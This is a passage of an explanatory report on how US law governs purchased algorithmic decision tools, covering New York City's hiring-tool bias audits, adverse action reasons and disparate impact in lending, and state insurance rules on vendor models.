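An auditor can calculate the figures the law requires from a list of applicants with each person's sex, race and result. This kind of audit is therefore feasible for a purchased tool, because it doesn't require model weights or training data. Even so, auditors interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance* described serious trouble obtaining data they thought they needed. The employer often cannot help, because neither it nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's training data or how the system works. Local Law 144 gives the employer no right to demand anything from the vendor, but it does give the vendor a commercial reason to cooperate, since customers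 in New York cannot lawfully use a covered tool without an audit.

### What the impact ratio measures

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In a hypothetical example, a courier company receives applications from 500 white and 500 Black people. Its purchased screening tool selects 200 of the white applicants (40 per cent) and 140 of the Black applicants (28 per cent). The impact ratio is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70, for Black applicants and 1 for white applicants.

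The auditor makes the same comparison between men and women, and between combined groups such as Hispanic women and white men. The law does not require figures on age or disability. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, this exception removed 20 per cent of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

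Many tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the median is a poor substitute for an employer's real cutoff. A tool might score 1,000 men and 1,000 women and place 520 men and 480 women above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them are men, the ratio among interviewees is 0.54, but the audit would still report 0.92.

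### Publication without a passing score

The courier company can publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result.

In US employment practice, the same figure serves as a warning when it falls below 0.8, the federal threshold known as the *four-fifths* guideline. A ratio of 0.70 would not prove illegal discrimination, but it could prompt an investigation. The guideline may lose its official standing if the EEOC withdraws its disparate-impact guidelines as planned, but the city would still require employers to publish their ratios.

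Lawmakers relied on publicity instead of a minimum score, hoping that applicants could avoid employers with poor results and that employers would demand fairer tools. But the city keeps no central collection of audits, so an applicant has to find each one on the employer's website. An employer with a bad result might also decide that breaking the audit law is less of a financial risk than publishing. The penalty for a violation is between $500 and $1,500 a day, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, though the law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. A published ratio of 0.70 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination claim worth more than this maximum, and no federal rule protects an employer that publishes in good faith.

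### When an employer can use other people's data

An audit can use *historical data*, meaning records from real use of the tool, and the auditor may combine records from several employers. An employer can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool and so has none to contribute.

Pooling makes sense for small employers, whose own figures can vary a lot by chance, but it can also hide a problem. In the example below, the courier company's vendor also supplies a large retailer, and one auditor combines the two companies' records.

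| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 1,800 of 4,500 (40%) | 1,710 of 4,500 (38%) | 0.95 |
| Courier company | 200 of 500 (40%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) | 1,850 of 5,000 (37%) | 0.93 |

The courier company can post the pooled audit, and a Black applicant who reads it will see a ratio of 0.93. The company may not know its own ratio unless it asks the auditor to calculate it separately, which the law does not require.

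Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. One company might select 60 per cent of applicants of every race, and another 20 per cent. If 800 white and 200 Black people apply to the first, and 200 white and 800 Black people apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 52 per cent for white applicants and 28 per cent for Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is then 0.54, although it is 1 at each company. A pooled figure is therefore weak evidence about any one employer, whether or not it shows a gap.

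If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, an audit can use *test data*, meaning any data that did not come from real use. Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144* notes that the published summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was produced. This disclosure matters because the rules leave room for meaningless tests. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number function, which will tend to produce ratios near 1 however biased the real tool is.

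### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six that included two people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 per cent used test data, and it was unclear which type the rest used.

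In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. *Null Compliance* gives a more favourable impression, because only nine of the 386 ratios in its earlier, smaller collection were below 0.8. The results differ partly because the 53 per cent counts audits rather than ratios, and each audit contains many ratios but is counted if even one is low.

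The real ratios may be worse or better than the published ones, since 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could shift a group's selection rate. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* further applicants did not state their group, the true rate could be anywhere from *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). Both limits assume that all *x* applicants belonged to the group, with the tool rejecting them all at the lower limit and selecting them all at the upper.

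For example, an audit might show that a tool selected 36 of 100 Black applicants and 40 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black, the Black selection rate would be 24 per cent (36 ÷ 150) if none of the 50 were selected, for a ratio of 0.60. If all 50 were selected, the rate would be 57 per cent (86 ÷ 150), for a ratio of 1.43.

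On this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is deliberately extreme, because the unknown applicants will rarely all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent, which is still enough to make a published ratio slightly above 0.8 unreliable.

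Readers also have trouble telling which use of a tool an audit describes. In 62 per cent of the audits, the job could not be identified. This matters because an acceptable overall ratio can conceal adverse impact in particular positions, as it did in the pymetrics records. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably included some results from the same analyses. That would be legitimate if the data had been pooled, but a reader comparing the four employers might be looking at the same numbers several times.

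Auditors do not always calculate the ratio the same way, either. More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible under the legal definition. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could count as the most-selected group. Some auditors and vendors also drew broad conclusions from limited data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing.

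### Why so few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The employers were chosen at random from a list mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The study found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

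These numbers are too low to reflect every employer that uses hiring software, but most hiring software is not necessarily covered. The city's rules apply to a tool only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

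Two employers could therefore use the same CV ranker and have different duties. An employer that automatically rejects everybody who scores below 65 needs an audit, but one whose recruiters give the score the same weight as work experience does not. Each employer decides which description fits its own use, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Under Colorado's October draft rules, by contrast, an employer whose decisions match a tool's output would often have to show that the tool did not materially influence those decisions.

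The term *null compliance* describes cases in which an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may use no such tool, may have decided its tool is outside the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may be unaware of the law, or have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website. It may have sent notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Or it may have paid for an audit and kept the results private.

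The employers' own answers partly support the innocent explanations. Of the 26 that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer that used such tools had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether. But employers that ignored the law had little reason to answer a survey about it, and some that answered may have misread the law. Several employers stated on their websites that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough to fall outside the law's definition.

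The interviews also provide direct evidence that employers withheld audits. Multiple auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Some thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths threshold. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

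The narrow definition probably explains much of the employers' silence, since it lets them use a score routinely without an audit. The auditors' accounts show that some evasion occurred but not how common it was. Even so, a law that few employers think applies to them does little to protect applicants. Industry groups had lobbied over the definition while the city was writing its rules, so the narrow scope was not just an oversight.

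Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before they use a covered tool. A register would make audits easier to find, but an employer that considers its tool outside the law's scope would still file nothing. To close that gap, the city would need to make employers declare which tools they use and why they think the law does not apply.

### The state's audit of the city

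The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

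The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public information line, and tried to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants also cannot easily know they have grounds to complain, because the employer may not have told them about the tool.

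The Comptroller also rechecked 32 companies that the department had checked, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which itself carries out these audits. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none. But it suggests that an employer could post a defective audit without much risk.

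The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to go much beyond responding to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, check that audits are annual, consult the city's technology office, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The agreed changes would therefore help most when an applicant already suspects a problem.

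### What the city has changed since

Under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, but the city does not appear to have changed Local Law 144. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more investigations that rely on data and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's plan for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

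It is not yet clear how much of this new capacity will go to hiring tools, since the department is also pursuing personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions. As late as August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described tighter enforcement as possible if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect the city's own employees, including their hiring. It adds no duties for private employers and does not change the definition of a covered tool.

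Connecticut has drawn on the New York City law but does not require employers to test their tools for bias. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and employees about a covered tool, including its trade name and the sources of its data. If someone sues for discrimination, a court may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account, which gives employers a reason to test a purchased tool voluntarily. In New York City, the compulsory audit may produce evidence that an employer would prefer not to publish.

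## US lending: giving reasons for a refusal that a vendor's model produced

Refused borrowers in the United States have a right to individual reasons, which New York City's bias audits do not give job applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 1976 Congress amended it to require specific reasons for an *adverse action*, such as refusing a loan, closing an account or making its terms worse. The lender must give these reasons even if a vendor built the model that led to the refusal.

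### What the notice must say

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send an *adverse action notice*. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score, so giving only the score and cutoff would not be enough, though it might satisfy Colorado's act.

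The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, explains the requirements for these reasons in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored or considered. The lender may not leave out a principal factor because it would puzzle the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must include that in the notice. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

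The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant can then check whether the lender has the right address history, but will not learn how many years would have been enough.

Many lenders also buy a general credit score from a credit bureau or another agency. The Fair Credit Reporting Act then requires the lender to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. Sellers of credit scores have long supplied codes for these factors with each score, so lenders do not have to identify the factors themselves. Under the CFPB's interpretation, the key factors behind a credit score do not count as the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan.

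If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a lender refuses a borrower because of rental history, the borrower's rights therefore depend on how the lender obtained the record.

A bank cannot avoid explaining a purchased score by asking a loan officer to write the notice. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score was borderline and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both.

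Under the interpretation, a lender that receives applications through a third party and lets it send the notices is not liable for the third party's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information in time and has reasonable procedures. This suits a car dealer passing on a bank's reasons, but it fits a vendor's platform badly because the bank may be waiting for the vendor to supply the reasons.

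### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce the law, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use models for credit decisions if the models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender could not defend itself by arguing that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB added in a note that many explanation methods only approximate a model, and that a lender that uses one must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

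A second CFPB circular (2023) covered the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons that lenders can tick. The CFPB said lenders may not tick the nearest reason if it does not accurately and specifically describe the real one. If a card company lowered somebody's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. Colorado's draft rules would accept reasons about that general.

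Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it was cutting back enforcement and would issue guidance only where that reduced the burden of compliance. It also said that much of its past guidance was inconsistent with the statutes, but did not identify either circular as an example, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Liput's trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) attributes the 2022 position to a new "Circular 2026-03", but this may be a mistake for the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

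The withdrawal left the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation unchanged, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) (2025), an advocacy group, points out. The regulation requires specific reasons and has no exception for complex models, so the 2022 conclusion still follows from its text. A bank that cannot explain a purchased scorer still breaks that rule. The CFPB is less likely to act against it, but other regulators, state attorneys general and refused applicants still can.

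### How a score becomes a list of reasons

On a traditional scorecard, each factor earns a fixed number of points, so a lender can see which factors lost an applicant the most points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor often depends on the others, so lenders and vendors commonly use *Shapley values*, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In credit scoring, a Shapley value is a factor's average contribution to the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant.

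In an invented example, a bank buys a scorer and refuses anyone who gets less than 580. The scorer starts at 700 points and makes these deductions:

- 1 point for each percentage point of their card limits that the applicant uses
- 10 points for each year of credit history short of ten
- 10 points for each year in the current job short of five
- a further 40 points if the applicant uses more than half of their limits and has less than five years of credit history

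The bank refuses an applicant who scores 480. It could compare her with a typical applicant just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants.

| | Refused applicant | Typical applicant just above the pass mark | Average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card limits used | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Credit history | 3 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| Time in current job | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
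| Score | 480 | 590 | 630 |

To compare her with the average applicant, the bank starts from 630 and replaces the average applicant's details with hers, one at a time. Raising card use from 40 to 70 per cent lowers the score by 30 points. Shortening the credit history from nine years to three then lowers it by another 100, 60 for the missing years and 40 for the extra deduction, which now applies.

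The order matters, though. If the bank shortens the history first, the score falls by only 60 points, and raising the card use afterwards lowers it by another 70. The three factors can be changed in six orders, and card use comes before history in half of them. The Shapley value is therefore 50 points for card use, the average of 30 and 70, and 80 points for history, the average of 100 and 60. Time in the job accounts for 20 points in any order. The three values add up to 150, the full difference between 630 and 480.

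The same calculation gives a different result if the reference is the typical applicant just above the pass mark. That person's credit history is also under five years, so the extra 40 points come entirely from card use.

| Factor | Points lost against the applicant just above the pass mark | Points lost against the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Card limits used | 90 | 50 |
| Credit history | 10 | 80 |
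| Time in current job | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 150 |

The main reason for the refusal is her card debt with one reference and her short credit history with the other, even though both calculations use the same scorer and neither contains an error.

The applicant would score 580 and pass if she cut her card use to 10 per cent, which she might manage within months, or if she had six more years of credit history. A what-if explanation of the kind the EU's Court of Justice suggested could show her both options, but Regulation B does not require one.

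The CFPB's interpretation lets a lender identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any method that produces substantially similar results, which is a loose test because the two approved methods can disagree. This bank could avoid the problem by listing all three factors. But when a scorer uses hundreds of factors, a notice with four reasons has to omit most of them, and the choice of reference group affects which ones the applicant sees. The bank should at least know which reference group its vendor uses.

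A bank could calculate Shapley values without seeing the vendor's formula by submitting made-up applications and reading the scores. This takes much more work as the number of factors grows. With 20 factors, there are more than a million ways to combine the applicant's details with the reference applicant's, so an outsider would usually estimate the values from a sample of these combinations. A vendor with access to the model can often calculate the values faster. The bank would also need to control every input, which it cannot do if the vendor adds rental records that the bank never sees.

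### How far lenders can trust the tools

In 2022 Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University and P-R Stark of FinRegLab, a research organisation, tested explanation tools from seven vendors on credit models. For their paper *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, they changed the factors that a tool had identified for refused applicants and checked whether this lowered the predicted risk more than changing other factors did. Some tools passed even with complex models, but quality varied and the tools often chose different factors for the same person. The results were encouraging for lenders that choose and check a tool carefully, but they concern conventional scoring models and predate the large language models that vendors now sell.

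In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva constructed simple classifiers in which a factor that was irrelevant to a prediction received a larger Shapley value than one that mattered. A lender using Shapley values to explain a refusal could therefore calculate them correctly and still name the wrong reason. Because the researchers built these classifiers to demonstrate the failure, their results do not show how often it happens with real credit scorers. The results still give a lender grounds to test the stated reasons, for instance by changing the named factors and scoring the application again.

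### What supervisors ask about purchased models

Bank supervisors, by contrast, want to know whether a bank could lose money because a purchased model is wrong or because somebody misuses it. Banks validate, monitor and document their models to prevent this, a process called *model risk management*.

From 2011, the main guidance was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. In it, the Federal Reserve told banks to validate purchased models as well as their own, and to expect vendors to supply evidence about a product's design, intended use and testing. Banks were also supposed to keep enough in-house knowledge to cope if the vendor stopped supporting the model.

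On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, acknowledges that a vendor may not give a bank the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model. The principles still apply. Sound practice includes:

- having somebody inside or outside the bank validate the product
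- understanding its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance
- monitoring whether it stays accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose
- documenting and justifying any changes made to suit the bank

The guidance does not explain how a bank should understand a model's development data if the vendor keeps the data secret. It suggests that, for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining the theory behind it. A bank could do both with a purchased scoring model if it can run enough tests.

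SR 26-2 gives a bank less leverage over a reluctant vendor than SR 11-7 did. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance's expectations for vendor models as "streamlined". The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so many of the banks that depend most on vendors fall outside its main audience. It states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

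A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. Other AI models remain covered. If a bank uses a language model to estimate applicants' income from their bank statements and feeds the estimate into a conventional scorer, the guidance covers the scorer but not the language model. Regulation B makes no such distinction, so if a low income estimate was a principal reason for a refusal, the bank must say so, and it should be able to check that the estimate was right.

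Supervisors may eventually fill this gap. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) reports that the agencies plan a request for information on generative and agentic AI. In May the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for clear expectations about how banks manage risks from AI vendors, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). PYMNTS reported in November that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

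A bank that follows SR 26-2 closely may still miss discrimination, because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A credit-scoring model can predict defaults well overall and still lead the bank to refuse reliable Black borrowers more often than reliable white ones, which a check of overall accuracy would not reveal.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

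For almost fifty years, Regulation B gave banks a separate reason to look for such gaps, because it recognised disparate impact as the "effects test". The wording dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026).

In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, and in November the CFPB proposed to remove the test from Regulation B. It adopted the change as proposed on 22 April 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Since 21 July the regulation has stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and lenders must still give reasons for a refusal. Colorado's legislature likewise kept a duty to explain decisions and dropped one concerning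 their effects on groups.

Courts can reject the CFPB's interpretation of ECOA, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether they will. A refused borrower can still argue that the statute covers disparate impact. The lender would have a strong defence, because ECOA protects lenders that comply in good faith with an official regulation, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid.

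Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in May, include a civil rights organisation and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). SolasAI sells software for finding less discriminatory models, so it has expertise but also a commercial interest in the old rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October in a federal court in Massachusetts, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The first case was still pending then, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

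The Fair Housing Act also applies to home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it does cover disparate impact. The CFPB's rule cannot change that ruling. But federal supervisors have become less likely to look for such cases. The OCC, for example, has removed disparate impact from its examinations. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the new rule as part of a wider effort to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement.

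A lender that still wants to compare outcomes by race often lacks the data, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask for an applicant's race, except for mortgages and in a few other cases. For a car loan or a credit card, lenders usually estimate race from surnames and home addresses. These estimates can reveal a large gap across thousands of applicants, but they are often wrong about individuals. Testing is still needed because, according to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records, which lenders increasingly use, can act as proxies for protected characteristics.

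### What states still require

Some states still prohibit disparate impact in lending. New Jersey has adopted its own rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that set a different cutoff for each race would certainly have that problem. It is less clear that a lender would have it if it compared several models that don't use race as an input and picked an accurate one with a smaller racial gap. The lender would consider race when choosing the model, but the model would apply the same criteria to every applicant.

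Colorado's new act will also apply to banks from January, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. However, a federal credit notice can serve as the state notice if it meets the requirements of both laws.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which refinances student loans. The attorney general alleged that one of Earnest's models used the *cohort default rate*, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. An applicant could lose points because other people had defaulted. The attorney general said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Under a separate rule, Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The attorney general also alleged that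 some of Earnest's adverse action notices gave inaccurate reasons.

Earnest did not admit the allegations. It agreed to stop both practices, test its models, consider less discriminatory alternatives and report to the attorney general. The settlement relied on state consumer protection law as well as ECOA, so the federal rule does not remove the risk for other lenders in Massachusetts. However, no court ruled on the state's theory.

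Earnest could remove the college default rate from its model because it controlled the model. A bank that had bought a scoring model from a vendor might not know that the model used the same factor. A refusal notice that accurately named "default rate of college attended" would alert both the bank and the applicant. The bank would not find out if the vendor's software described the factor as "education".

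### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart supplies banks with a model they use to make loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart's website for three hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. The quotes showed that the choice of college could affect the price, but three quotes could not show how the model treated Black applicants in general.

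Later that year Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that the model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants. It then looked for less discriminatory alternatives and found one that appeared to narrow the gap with a small loss of predictive accuracy. Upstart did not adopt it, and the two sides could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

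Relman Colfax proposed that lenders take account of the uncertainty in any measure of a model's accuracy. In a hypothetical test, a lender compares the accuracy of two models on pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid. The current model gives the defaulter the higher risk in 72.0 per cent of pairs and the alternative does so in 71.8 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.5 points. Under the firm's approach, the lender should treat the two models as equally accurate and use the fairer one. Upstart was unwilling to treat a small measured loss of accuracy as no loss, because a lender with a less accurate model can expect more defaults or fewer good loans.

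Both positions have a weakness. The margin of error shrinks as the test sample grows, so under Relman Colfax's approach a lender with more data could reject an alternative that a smaller lender would have to accept. But if any measurable loss is enough to reject an alternative, a lender will almost never have to adopt one, since its current model is usually the most accurate it could find. A better test would compare the estimated financial cost of the lost accuracy with the number of additional people who would get loans, though somebody would still have to decide how much cost is reasonable.

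Upstart's partner banks had less information than the monitor did, but a bank can always ask its vendor whether a fairer version of the model exists and what the trade-offs would be. Regulation B has given banks no reason to do so since July 2026.

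## US insurance: regulators who look past the insurer to the vendor

The states regulate most US insurance, so the CFPB's change to Regulation B does not apply to it. State regulators can examine an insurer's records and, for many products, review its prices and the models used to set them. Several now want to question the companies that supply those models.

Insurance law uses the term *unfair discrimination* differently from employment law. Insurers may price by risk, charging a bad driver more than a good one. Traditionally, a price difference is unfair if expected claims and costs do not justify it. A pricing model can therefore produce a large price gap between racial groups and still be lawful in many states, if it predicts claims and does not use race itself.

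### The model bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It has no force until a state issues it. The bulletin reminds insurers of existing law instead of creating new duties. According to a draft from NAIC (2023), decisions that AI systems make or support must comply with all applicable insurance laws.

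The same rule covers purchased systems. An insurer needs a process for checking that a vendor's product meets the legal standards the insurer must meet, according to a summary on the legal publishing site JD Supra. The bulletin also encourages insurers to consider contract terms that give them audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' enquiries. It puts no direct duties on vendors, as Sullivan & Cromwell note, and it only encourages testing for errors and bias.

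About half the states have adopted the bulletin. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* counted 24 in April 2025, plus four with their own related rules, and found little sign of enforcement. A year later, the monitoring site Shadow AI Watch (2026) counted 25.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August 2026 that testing rights and notice of important updates can be hard to obtain from vendors. The minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) include his presentation. A small insurer whose vendor refuses both requests is still responsible for the product.

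### Colorado's test for unfair discrimination

Colorado went further in 2021 with a separate insurance statute, which insurers mostly follow instead of the state's later general AI act. The statute, section 10-3-1104.9, covers insurers' use of *external consumer data*, such as credit scores, shopping habits, education and court records, and of any algorithm or model that uses such data. Using the data or model is unfair discrimination if three things are true:

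- it correlates with race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic
- it leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group
- the negative outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs

Suppose a car insurer buys a risk score that a vendor calculates from shopping and location records. The score raises Black customers' premiums by an average of $90 a year more than white customers'. If Black customers' claims cost $30 more on average, the remaining $60 looks like unfair discrimination, but if they cost $85 more, the insurer has a good defence. The statute sets no threshold for the excess and leaves the details to regulations for each type of insurance.

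The first of these, Regulation 10-1-1, is a governance rule that took effect for life insurers in November 2023. An insurer must give its board responsibility for oversight, keep an inventory of its external data and models with version numbers, document how it tests them for unfair discrimination, monitor them for changes in performance and explain how it selects vendors. It must also report to the state's Division of Insurance. In October 2025 the Division extended the regulation to private car insurance and health benefit plans, but not to home insurance.

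An insurer can have all these procedures and still use a discriminatory model. The Division therefore published a separate draft regulation in September 2023 that prescribed tests for life insurance underwriting. It had not adopted that draft when it extended the governance rules two years later.

Life insurers rarely know their applicants' race, and the 2021 statute does not require them to ask. The draft would have required them to estimate it with *Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding*, which uses a person's names and where they live. In a simplified example with only two groups, an applicant has a surname shared by equal numbers of Black and white people, so the odds that she is Black start at 1 to 1. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans but 1 in every 10,000 white Americans, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. If her first name is also twice as common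 among Black people, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. Errors in these estimates can distort the gap an insurer measures between racial groups.

The insurer would then compare approval rates, allowing for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and amount of cover. If it approved 90 per cent of white applicants and 83 per cent of comparable Black applicants, the gap would be seven percentage points. A statistically significant gap of five points or more would trigger a second round of tests to find which external data contributed to it. The draft set a similar threshold of 5 per cent for differences in premiums.

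An insurer could do the first round without its vendor's help, because it has the names, addresses and decisions. In the second round, if the vendor supplies one score calculated from 200 pieces of data, the insurer can find out that the score contributes to the gap but not which of the 200 is responsible. The draft would still have required the insurer to identify it.

### New York's answer to vendors' assurances

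The New York State Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. It applies to every insurer authorised in the state but covers only underwriting and pricing, while Colorado's statute also covers marketing and claims. The letter is guidance on how the department interprets existing law.

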